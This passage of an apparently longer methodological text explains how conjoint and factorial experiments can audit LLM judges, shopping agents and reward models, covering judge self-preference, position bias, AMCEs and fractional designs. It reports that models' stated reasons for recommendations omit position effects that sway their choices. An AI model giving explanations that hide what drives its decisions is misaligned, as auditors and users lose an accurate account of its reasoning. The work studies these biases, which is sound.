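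Awuni and colleagues also had two annotators compare some of the answers without knowing their source. Adding these verdicts to the regression hardly changed the same-family coefficient, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds, although the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. Averaging over the two answer orders probably shrank the same-family lift, as it shrinks style preferences, because the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs.

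### How both results can be right

The judges in the two blind experiments saw different material. In Awuni and colleagues' study, each candidate chose every word of its answer. In the story experiment, all the models chose from the same 200 sentences, and the order was shuffled.

This matters if judges favour text that is predictable to them. The likelihood of a text under a language model combines the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Awuni and colleagues measured the likelihood of the first 400 characters of every answer under each judge. The typical probability per token was about 0.50 for answers from the judge's own family and 0.25 for answers from other families. Before they added this measure to the regression, an answer from the judge's family had about 35% higher odds of winning than a comparable answer from another family. Adding it reduced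 the figure to 12%, with the coefficient falling by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

The blind experiment by Chae and colleagues is good evidence against a strong, general preference among judges for their own story choices, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of familiar wording. They argue that familiarity should have produced self-preference in this experiment too, since each model had recognisable habits of selection. But the likelihood a judge assigns to a shuffled list of ready-made sentences probably depends very little on which model chose them.

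Awuni and colleagues stress that the fall of 61% doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Models from one family may share training data that gives them both similar phrasing and similar ideas of a good answer. Pombal and colleagues found that predictability did not fully explain self-preference in code. Among the texts that judges found most predictable, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass a failed test in their own code as in code from other families. The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for instruction-following, so little or no self-preference remained in those tasks.

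The judging format may also have contributed. Chae and colleagues' judges scored one selection at a time, while Awuni and colleagues' judges compared two answers. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons.

Removing prose let Chae and colleagues test the effect of the label alone, but it also removed most of the cues that could help a judge recognise its own work, such as vocabulary, sentence structure, formatting and the way it builds an argument. In code, Pombal and colleagues found self-preference only where judges recognised the program as their own (a ratio of 1.88, compared with 0.72 where they did not). The story task also has no correct answers, so it can't show whether a judge overlooks its own mistakes. The research proposals were in prose, but they had a uniform style and were matched on blind scores, so they couldn't reveal a blind preference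 for a judge's own writing either.

### Changing the style and keeping the source

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) changed the wording of answers. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, replacing two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose its own answer. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality can't easily explain the result. In a separate check of 500 examples, human raters found the original and edited versions equally good.

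Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They suggest that once the style was the same, the judge chose the option it agreed with. In another test, each model wrote the explanation for the other's option. The three larger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the explanation for it. Both the chosen option and the explanation therefore seem to matter, although an explanation contains arguments as well as style.

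An extension of the story experiment could separate these causes better. Several models would each write story plans from the same sets of chosen constraints, so that who chose the constraints and who wrote the prose varied independently. Every judge would score every plan with each authorship label and with no label. If wording matters, judges should favour plans they wrote, whoever chose the constraints. If shared taste matters, they should favour plans based on constraints they chose, even when another model wrote the prose.

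Awuni and colleagues propose testing familiarity more directly by varying a text's predictability while keeping its quality fixed. An auditor could write two paraphrases of one answer that people rate as equally good, one more probable under a Qwen judge and the other more probable under a Yi judge. Both judges would then compare the two paraphrases. If each judge tended to choose the one to which it assigned higher probability, a difference in general quality could not explain the result, because it would lead both judges to prefer the same text.

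## Conjoint designs that vary many attributes at once

A crossed design with many attributes soon becomes too large to run. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) asked Americans to judge imaginary presidential candidates who differed in eight attributes, including religion, profession, income and age. Six attributes had six levels and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. The 311 respondents rated only 3,466 candidate descriptions, or profiles.

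In a conjoint experiment of this kind, the experimenter draws the level of each attribute at random for every profile, shows a few profiles together and asks for a choice or a rating. Most possible profiles appear once or never, but each level of a six-level attribute appears in nearly 600 of the 3,466 profiles shown, which is enough to estimate its average effect.

### From ranked combinations to random profiles

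In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed conjoint measurement, a theory of when a ranking of combinations is enough to put each attribute on a numerical scale. Suppose a judge ranks answers that vary in length and correctness. If the ranking meets certain consistency conditions, we can assign points to each level of length and correctness so that the totals reproduce the ranking. One condition is that a judge that ranks long correct answers above short correct ones must also rank long incorrect answers above short incorrect ones. When the conditions hold, some rescaling of the scores removes every interaction, so whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. Loftus later found the same ambiguity in memory experiments.

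Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea to marketing in 1971. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes the early method, in which respondents rated complete product descriptions and the analyst worked out how much each feature contributed to the rating, which marketers call its part-worth. In 1974, the economist Daniel McFadden published the conditional logit, which estimates such contributions from choices.

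Most conjoint methods start from a theory of how people decide, such as adding up each option's part-worths and picking the option with the highest total. Hainmueller and colleagues dropped that requirement by defining an average effect that random assignment can identify however respondents reach their decisions. This suits language models, since nobody knows how they combine attributes.

### The average marginal component effect

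The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, taken over a stated distribution of the other attributes. In notation close to that of Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, it is

$$\text{AMCE}(\ell, \ell_0) = E_A\big[\bar{Y}(\ell, A) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A)\big]$$

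Here $\ell$ is the level of interest, $\ell_0$ is the reference level and $A$ is the profile's other attributes. $\bar{Y}$ is the chance that a profile with those attributes wins, averaged over respondents and the profiles it could be paired with.

In a hypothetical audit, a judge compares pairs of answers. Each answer is correct or incorrect and either cites sources or doesn't, and the auditor decides both by tossing a coin. The answers win this often:

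| | No sources | Sources | Effect of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Correct | 65% | 75% | +10 points |

The AMCE of citing sources is its main effect on the win rate. Here it is 15 percentage points, the average of 20 for incorrect answers and 10 for correct ones. If 90% of the answers were correct and the rivals stayed the same, the AMCE would be 11 points, so an AMCE means little unless the auditor also states the distribution of attributes used to compute it.

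There are too many possible profiles (186,624) to average the effects cell by cell. But the experimenter assigns the attributes independently, so answers with and without sources have the same mix of other attributes on average. The overall win rate of answers with sources minus that of answers without sources is therefore an unbiased estimate of the AMCE. A single linear regression, with an indicator for every level except the reference levels, estimates all the AMCEs together. Molitor and colleagues show that this works even when attributes interact, because each coefficient still equals the average effect.

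Hainmueller and colleagues also assume that earlier comparisons don't affect later ones and that the order of the profiles doesn't matter. An auditor can satisfy the first assumption by making each comparison a separate call to the model. Order does affect many LLM judges' choices, so the auditor should randomise it and estimate its effect like that of any other attribute.

### Bradley–Terry as a logit with two options

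McFadden's conditional logit gives each option $j$ a utility $U_j$, a number for how attractive it is, and converts the utilities into choice probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

With only two options, $a$ and $b$, dividing the top and bottom by $e^{U_a}$ gives

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{U_a}}{e^{U_a} + e^{U_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_a - U_b)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, with utilities in place of scores. An option whose utility is 1 higher than each rival's wins 73% of the time against one rival, 58% against two and 28% against seven.

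In a conjoint analysis, an option's utility is the sum of contributions from its attributes. Xu and colleagues' equation with quality, style and position terms is therefore a conditional logit for two answers. Its coefficients measure changes in log-odds and depend on the assumed formula, whereas an average marginal component effect (AMCE) is a change in probability that can be defined without assuming one.

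The logit also assumes that the ratio of two options' probabilities, $e^{U_a - U_b}$, stays the same regardless of which other options are available. This can fail if a judge sees several answers at once. Adding a near copy of answer $a$ might take most of its wins from $a$ and hardly any from $b$.

### What AI shopping agents respond to

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a mock online shop for testing language models that shop for people. Two of the five authors work at the company MyCustomAI. The October 2025 version tests Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model receives a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, along with a request to pick a good one for a typical person.

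The products are real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 scenarios, changing the following at random:

| Attribute | Random change |
|---|---|
| Position | Shuffle all eight products |
| "Sponsored" tag | Add to between one and four products |
| "Overall Pick" tag | Add to one product that isn't sponsored |
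| Scarcity tag ("Only 3 Remaining", for example) | Add to one product with neither of the other tags |
| Price | Multiply by a random factor, usually between 0.74 and 1.35 |
| Rating | Move up or down by at most 80% of its distance from 5 stars |
| Number of reviews | Multiply by a random factor, usually between 0.37 and 2.7 |

They then fitted a conditional logit with a coefficient for each attribute and a constant $\theta_j$ for each product, which captures its brand, picture and description. The same product appeared with many prices and in many positions, so the model could separate the effects of price and position from $\theta_j$. Xu and colleagues' paired design works for the same reason.

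| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column (against fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Sponsored | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| Overall Pick | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Logarithm of number of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

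To turn a coefficient into a probability, we multiply the product's odds by $e$ raised to the coefficient. A product that GPT-4.1 chooses 10% of the time has odds of 0.111. The Sponsored tag multiplies these by $e^{-0.248} = 0.78$, which gives odds of 0.087, or a probability of 8.0%. The Overall Pick tag raises a 10% probability to 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini.

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. With eight identical products, a model without position bias would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product 37% of the time and the bottom right one 4%, while Claude would choose the second product in the top row most often, about 27% of the time.

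Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce these effects. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, the models still favoured particular positions, so the page layout was not the only cause. The favoured position also changed between versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the bottom row in the preview to the top row in the official release.

### Trading one attribute against another

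Dividing one coefficient by another gives a trade-off rate. Suppose a product moves to the top row and its seller multiplies the price by $\lambda$. Its utility stays the same if

$$\beta_{\text{top}} + \beta_{\text{price}} \ln \lambda = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = e^{-\beta_{\text{top}} / \beta_{\text{price}}}$$

For GPT-4.1, $\lambda$ is $e^{1.045/1.612} = 1.91$. Moving to the top row therefore offsets a price 1.91 times as high, an increase of 91%. The other price increases come from the same calculation:

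| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Overall Pick tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The 91% figure is weak evidence that a seller could nearly double the price, because only about 1.5% of listings in the experiment had a price that far above the original. The logarithm of the price factor had a standard deviation of 0.3, and the logarithm of 1.91 is 0.65. The 138% figure for Gemini is weaker still, since only about one listing in 500 had an increase that large. These rates rely on the assumption that a given percentage increase always has the same effect on utility. The 28% figure for a slightly higher rating is much more reliable, because the experiment included many price changes of that size.

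Coefficients can also mispredict choices within the tested range if the type of choice changes. For GPT-4.1, a rating 0.1 stars higher multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 2.3. If one of eight otherwise identical products in random positions has that advantage, the fitted equation predicts that GPT-4.1 will choose it about 23% of the time. Allouah and colleagues ran almost the same test separately, and GPT-4.1 chose the higher-rated product about 85% of the time. A small difference can be decisive when the products are otherwise identical, but the coefficient is an average over choices in the main experiment, where products differed in many ways.

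A judge may nearly always choose the politer of two otherwise identical answers, yet give politeness little weight when the answers also differ in accuracy. An audit that uses counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one attribute, tests only the first case. A conjoint design measures how much an attribute matters when other attributes vary too, which is usually closer to the comparisons people use the judge to make.

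### Twelve models recommend a hotel

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, estimated AMCEs directly. They asked twelve language models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Fable 5, to recommend one of five invented hotels. Each model made 3,024 choices. Baig and Ali are affiliated with Fandaqah, a company in the travel and hospitality sector, which also provided the computing resources.

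Each hotel had a short card with one line per attribute, or no line if it lacked, say, an eco-certification. The experimenters drew seven attributes independently and with equal probability for each level, and shuffled the order of the cards. The prompt came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. With five hotels, each has a 20% chance of winning on average. The pooled AMCEs, in percentage points, were as follows:

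| Change | AMCE | Equivalent price per night |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | $126 |
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 | $40 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | $33 |
| First in the list instead of later | +2.9 | $12 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | $6 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 | $0.50 |
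| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 | −$7 |
| $189 instead of $129 | −21.4 | |
| $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 | |

For management responses, Baig and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect under 1.5 points would not matter. The confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.7, so they could conclude the average effect was negligible. A non-significant result alone would not have justified that conclusion, since it can also come from too little data.

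The dollar values assume that every dollar has the same effect. A hotel loses 30.0 points when its price rises from $129 to $249, or 0.25 points per dollar, so the 2.9-point advantage of being first is worth about $12. But the hotel loses 21.4 points over the first $60 and only 8.7 over the next $60, so being first is worth about $8 in the lower half of the price range and about $20 in the upper half. The $126 value for a top rating is even less reliable, because no two hotels in the experiment differed in price by more than $120.

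Pooling also hides large differences between models. The effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points. Position had almost no effect on most models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. The average describes this panel of twelve models, so a developer who uses one of them needs that model's figures.

Eco-certification is usually a minor attribute in human studies, so Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give it more weight than people do. Part of this may come from the prompts, because in a third of them the travellers were a couple who said that sustainability mattered to them. The certificate was worth $65 in those prompts, but still $39 in the business traveller's and $37 in the family's, so the couple's statement can't explain the whole effect. Showing people the same cards would give a firmer comparison.

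### Stated and revealed reasons

The models also gave a reason for each recommendation, so Baig and colleagues could compare how often a model mentioned an attribute with how much that attribute affected the choices. They measured the effect by importance share, which is the difference between an attribute's highest and lowest AMCE divided by the sum of these differences over all attributes. Rating had a share of 36%, price 34% and eco-certification 13%.

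The ranking of attributes by how often the models mentioned them broadly matched the ranking by importance. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.59 and 0.85 for every model. Position was the clearest exception. Its importance share was 4.1%, but the models mentioned it in at most 0.7% of their reasons, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed its effect.

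Chain membership seemed to show the opposite. One model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons, although the attribute's importance share was only 2.0%. This is weaker evidence of a misleading explanation because the 55% comes from one model and the 2.0% from the whole panel. An attribute can also matter in many choices and still have an average effect near zero, if it helps in some and hurts in others. Chain membership counted against a hotel as much as a $16.50 price increase when the traveller was the sustainability-minded couple, but made no detectable difference for the business traveller. To check the explanations, the auditor should compare each model's reasons with that model's AMCEs for each type of traveller.

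Importance shares also depend on the levels chosen for each attribute. If the highest price had been $189 and the other effects had stayed the same, price's share would have been about 27% instead of 34%. A model's explanations would not necessarily change with the share.

### From products to reward models

Both studies audit the choices language models make, rather than using the models as substitutes for human respondents, which is a separate and more doubtful practice. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies with language models in place of the participants. The models sometimes recovered the direction of an effect but did poorly on its size and on differences between groups of people. Such mismatches with human responses would not be a flaw in an audit, which studies the model's own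 choices.

An LLM judge does much the same task as the hotel assistant, so the auditor can replace hotels with responses and keep the rest of the design. A trained reward model doesn't choose at all. It scores each response separately, and here the rating version of conjoint analysis applies. Hainmueller and colleagues show that the same estimators work for ratings, with the score taking the place of the 0 or 1 for losing or winning. For version $j$ of a response to prompt $i$, the regression is

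$$R_{ij} = \alpha_i + \sum_l \beta_l x_{ijl} + e_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the score that the equation predicts for a version with none of the attributes, $x_{ijl}$ is 1 if the version has attribute $l$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_l$ is the attribute's average effect in points.

In the shopping study, Allouah and colleagues had to infer utilities from choices. A reward model outputs the equivalent of a utility directly, and the same text always gets the same score. The remainder $e_{ij}$ therefore contains everything the equation omits, such as interactions and accidental differences in wording, rather than random noise in the model's decisions. A large remainder is a reason to look for these omitted effects.

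An auditor can also calculate choices from the existing scores without calling the reward model again. Twelve random versions of a response give 66 possible pairs, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives a win probability for each pair. To study best-of-n selection, the auditor can repeatedly draw five versions, keep the one with the highest score, and calculate how much each attribute raises the chance of selection. This may rank the attributes differently than their average effects on the score do, since an attribute with a small average effect can still often determine which version wins when scores are close.

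### From attribute lists to prose

Rewriting prose tends to change several attributes at once, unlike editing the price line on a hotel card, which leaves the other lines untouched. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite product titles to appeal to the shopping agents. The rewrites raised the chosen product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. But each rewrite changed the title's order, emphasis and length together, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped.

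The closest equivalent to a hotel card is a response built from optional parts, such as an opening compliment, a list of sources, a worked example and a closing summary. The auditor can include any combination of them. It helps to write several wordings for each part and draw one at random, so that the result doesn't depend on a single sentence. The assembled text must still read naturally. If the summary refers to the worked example, for instance, removing the example also makes the response less coherent.

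Tone, confidence and clarity can't be added to or removed from a response separately from its wording, so the auditor can first draw a random list of levels and then have a language model write a response to match, using the same facts every time. Raters who don't know the list then check whether each response has the intended levels. The main analysis should compare responses by their assigned levels, even if the model sometimes missed them, because only the assigned levels are random. The model may fail to sound confident mainly when the facts are uncertain, so if responses were grouped by how confident they sounded to raters, the groups would also differ in how certain the facts were.

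An audit's result can depend on how the auditor measures an attribute in text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward, using 29,347 rated responses. The study estimated how much more weight an attribute had in the ratings of people who called it important. Averaged over seven attributes, the coefficient was 0.00 with text proxies for the attributes, 0.33 with composite measures and 0.85 with aggregate profiles. Depending on the measure, people's stated priorities looked irrelevant or fairly informative. A comparison of a judge's stated and revealed reasons could go wrong in the same way if, for example, it used word count to measure thoroughness.

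Prose also has far more attributes than a hotel card. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits importance weights for 87 text attributes, including readability, humour, confidence and verbosity, to describe what LLM judges respond to. Its list is a good source of attributes to test in an experiment, but no writer could set all 87 independently in one response.

### An average effect is not a majority preference

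*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction to what most voters prefer, because it combines how many respondents prefer something with how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose three judges compare answers that vary at random in correctness, sources and layout, with two equally likely levels each. Two judges decide by correctness first, then by sources, and choose a list over a paragraph only if the answers tie on both. The third always chooses a paragraph over a list. For the first two judges, layout matters in only a quarter of comparisons, so the AMCE of a list is +12.5 points. For the third it is −50 points. The panel's average AMCE is therefore −8.3 points, although two of the three judges prefer lists.

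*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* argues that the AMCE is still a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. In an election, it gives the average change in a candidate's expected share of the vote. Similarly, it gives the average change in win rate across the panel. A developer who switched from paragraphs to lists would lose 8.3 points on average, and would want to know this even though most of the judges like lists. If the panel decides by majority vote, however, the auditor should calculate the effect on the panel's verdict instead of the averaged AMCE.

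With a single judge, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) averages over prompts instead of voters. An attribute may help a response slightly on most prompts and hurt it badly on a few. Reporting the AMCE separately for each prompt type and judge makes such cases visible.

### Interactions when a factor has three levels

In the code audit, each factor had two levels, so there was only one interaction to calculate. With more levels, the usual interaction depends on which level the analyst picks as the reference, as Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, prove. In this hypothetical example, a reward model gives these average scores:

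| | Paragraph | List | Effect of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Long | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

If short is the reference level, the interaction between long and list is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, and an analyst would report that length and lists reinforce each other. If medium is the reference level, the interaction is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the analyst would report the opposite from the same six scores. Many attributes have no natural reference level. For example, in a Ugandan voting experiment that Egami and Imai reanalysed, one attribute was the candidate's record, with seven levels that combined past offices and performance.

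Their alternative, the average marginal interaction effect, compares a combination with what the average effects would predict. For levels $a$ and $b$ and a reference combination $(a_0, b_0)$, it is

$$\pi(a, b) = E[Y(a,b) - Y(a_0,b_0)] - \psi_A(a, a_0) - \psi_B(b, b_0)$$

where $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ are the average effects of changing each attribute separately. Changing the reference combination adds the same constant to every $\pi$, so the differences between combinations stay the same. In the example, medium lists score 0.25 above what the averages predict, long lists score exactly as predicted and short lists score 0.25 below. The averages depend on how common each level is, so the analyst still has to state the distribution.

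The usual interaction is still the right choice for a question about two particular levels, such as whether lists help long answers more than short ones. A test for any interaction gives the same result under either definition, because the interactions are all zero under one definition only if they are all zero under the other. With many attributes, the harder task is finding the few interactions that matter without reporting chance results. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) proposes a method for forced choices that keeps false positives low when only a few factors influence the decision.

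### Comparing coefficients across models

A logit coefficient reflects both how much an attribute matters and how consistent the choices are. Suppose two judges value sources equally, but the second judge's choices are twice as noisy. The noise halves all of the second judge's coefficients, so if the first judge's coefficient for sources is 1.0, the second's is 0.5.

In the shopping study, GPT-4.1 gives ratings more weight relative to price than Claude Sonnet 4 does. Its rating coefficient is 8.3, compared with 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, while their price coefficients are almost the same (−1.61 and −1.62). The rating coefficients alone wouldn't establish this, because more consistent choices enlarge all of a model's coefficients. Dividing by the price coefficient removes that effect, so the table of equivalent price increases is a better basis for comparing models than the table of coefficients.

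Noise also shrinks AMCEs, even though they are all in percentage points and Baig and colleagues, who prefer them for this purpose, call them scale-free. A model that chose at random would have an AMCE of zero for every attribute. In an otherwise even comparison, adding sources to one response would raise its win rate from 50% to 73% with the first judge but only to 62% with the second. This difference shows that sources change the first judge's verdict more often, but it isn't evidence that the judges value sources differently. Ratios help here too. When Baig and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0, the ratio of the rating effect to the price effect changed only from −1.07 to −1.06.

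Even a ratio of AMCEs is not a full exchange rate between attributes. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Involving a human in hiring decisions raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27.2 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5. They report that the two effects are about equal, but note that this comparison doesn't give the rate at which any applicant would trade one for the other. Estimating that rate would require a model of each applicant's choices or a direct comparison between the two improvements.

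### Combinations that cannot exist

Some combinations of attributes make no sense, such as a 50-word answer with five headings. In a study of attitudes to immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded profiles of hypothetical immigrants who were doctors or research scientists without at least two years of college. Excluding combinations makes the attributes involved dependent on each other, so a simple difference in averages no longer isolates the effect of each one.

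Suppose an auditor tests answers of 50 or 500 words, with either no headings or five, but excludes short answers with headings. The three remaining combinations are equally common, and their average scores are 4.0 for short answers, 5.0 for long answers without headings and 5.5 for long answers with headings. Comparing all answers with headings to all those without gives a difference of 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0, but half of this comes from length. Comparing only long answers gives the correct effect, 0.5. If several groups of answers, such as different lengths, include versions both with and without headings, the auditor compares the versions within each group and averages the differences, weighting the groups by a stated distribution. The resulting average marginal component effect (AMCE) applies only to answers that could appear with or without headings.

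The shopping study has a restriction of this kind on its tags, since no product could be both Sponsored and an Overall Pick. The logit has a separate coefficient for each tag, so their effects can be told apart. But adding the two coefficients to predict the effect of both tags would assume that the tags don't interact, and the experiment has no products with both tags to test this.

Egami and Imai repeat the standard advice to give unusual but possible combinations a small probability instead of excluding them. The auditor can then estimate their effects, though less precisely, and avoid the deliberate gaps of a partial design. Before excluding a combination, the auditor should check whether it is impossible or only rare in good writing. For example, a confident answer with no evidence should stay in the design because it is one of the combinations a preference model most needs to handle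 well.

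## Partial designs, sample size and what counts as a repetition

Each added two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so testing all combinations of ten factors requires 1,024 versions of every base item. The hotel and shopping experiments avoided this by drawing combinations at random. A fractional factorial design, which the statistician David Finney introduced in 1945, uses a subset of the cells chosen to keep the factors orthogonal. For ten factors, the standard designs have 128, 64, 32 or 16 cells. With fewer cells, some effects can no longer be told apart.

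### A half fraction of three factors

Suppose an auditor varies a worked example (A), headings (B) and a friendly greeting (C), and codes each as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The full design has eight versions. The auditor runs only the four in which the sign of C is the product of the signs of A and B. In this example, the reward model's true scores, apart from a constant, are

$$\text{score} = 0.5A + 0.3B - 0.2AB$$

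so the greeting has no effect. The four versions score as follows:

| Worked example (A) | Headings (B) | Greeting (C = AB) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1.0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.0 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |

To estimate a factor's coefficient, the auditor multiplies each score by the sign in that factor's column, adds the results and divides by four:

$$
\begin{aligned}
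A: \quad & (1.0 + 0.4 - 0.0 + 0.6)/4 = 0.5 \\
B: \quad & (1.0 - 0.4 + 0.0 + 0.6)/4 = 0.3 \\
C: \quad & (-1.0 - 0.4 - 0.0 + 0.6)/4 = -0.2
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two are correct, but the greeting is wrongly assigned −0.2. Going from absent to present is a change of two units, so the auditor would report that a greeting lowers the score by 0.4 points. This error occurs even though the scores in this example have no noise, because the columns for C and AB contain the same four signs and the calculation therefore returns the sum of their two coefficients.

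In the other four versions, C has the opposite sign to AB, and the same calculation gives +0.2. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct answer of zero. An auditor with many base items can therefore use one set of four versions for a randomly chosen half of the items and the other set for the rest. Each item still needs only four versions, and combining the two groups lets the auditor separate the effect of the greeting from the interaction.

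### Aliasing and resolution

Two effects are aliases if their signs match in every cell of the design, or are opposite in every cell. Here C = AB, and any sign multiplied by itself is +1, so multiplying both sides by C gives the design's defining relation, I = ABC, where I is a column of plus signs. Multiplying this relation by A gives A = BC, and multiplying it by B gives B = AC. The estimates for the worked example and the headings were therefore correct only because BC and AC had no effect.

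The resolution of a design is the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation, in Roman numerals. It determines the simplest interactions that can distort an estimate:

| Resolution | Simplest aliases of a main effect | Simplest aliases of a two-factor interaction | Cells for ten factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects | 16 |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions | 32 or 64 |
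| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 128 |

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, those in which the product of the five signs is +1. The estimate for each change therefore includes the interaction of the other four, and the estimate for each two-way interaction includes the interaction of the other three changes.

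Sengupta trained every combination twice with different random seeds, and the estimates for single changes differed by at most 0.004 nats of loss. Repeating the same combinations shows that the noise is small, but it can't separate the aliases.

### Whether high-order interactions are small

Users of fractional designs assume that interactions among many factors are small enough to ignore. In preference models, two-factor interactions clearly aren't. The code audit found an interaction of −0.071 between comments and correctness. If the auditor had added a third factor with no effect and set its sign to the product of those two, that factor would have appeared to lower the score by 0.036 points, which is half the size of the interaction and about 30% of the main effect of comments. A resolution III design is therefore risky for anything beyond a rough first screening.

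Experiments that hide parts of a model's input provide some evidence about interactions among three or more factors. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masked words, sentences or image patches in many combinations and recorded how the output changed. Its interaction coefficients come from the same signed sums of outputs as those in a factorial design. About 200 coefficients were enough to approximate the output in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, although the film reviews in the sentiment task had 256 to 512 words. For large interactions among several words, over 80% of the interactions formed by dropping one word were also among the largest. Still, methods that gave each part only a separate effect reproduced the outputs clearly less well.

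Other studies also found that few interactions are strong. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3–5% of interactions nearly reproduced a model's outputs on masked inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives theoretical conditions for this pattern. One condition is that the network doesn't rely on extremely high-order interactions, so the theory can't be used to show that it doesn't. The paper's measurements on sampled prompts are better evidence.

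Masking a word is very different from rewriting an answer in a more confident tone. A single strong interaction can also mislead an auditor if it is aliased with the factor of interest. However, an audit averages over many base items, so interactions that depend on the wording of one prompt will partly cancel. It seems reasonable to estimate average effects with a resolution V design, then run all combinations of the few factors that turn out to matter.

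A fractional design is a poor choice for finding rare combinations that cause failures. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) looked for such failures in prompts that combined demands about format, persona and urgency, and tested all 27 combinations of the three factors at three levels each. Its interaction term is the actual result minus the sum predicted from the separate effects. This term includes the two-factor interactions as well as the three-factor one, so a large value shows that the combination matters, but not whether the effect requires two of the factors or all three.

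### When a fraction saves money

Every extra cell needs another plot of land in a farming experiment, or more participants in a study of people. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on six changes to the feedback that health staff receive from clinical audits. The researchers randomly assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible combinations, and chose this half fraction for logistical reasons.

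Calls to a model are much cheaper. Xu and colleagues put the cost of roughly 200 comparisons by GPT-4o-mini at about 1.4 cents. At that rate, one call for each of the 1,024 versions of 50 base items would cost less than $4. But checking those 51,200 texts for unintended changes, at one minute each, would take a person more than 850 hours.

Well-made, checked texts are therefore the scarce resource in an audit. If a script assembles the versions from interchangeable parts, the auditor can check the parts and a sample of the results, then run the full design. If someone has to write or check every version separately, using only a fraction of the versions for each item leaves room for more base items. With 400 checked texts, the auditor can test 50 items in all eight versions of a three-factor design, or 100 items in four versions each. Using 100 items usually gives more precise estimates of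 the average effects, because effects vary so much between items.

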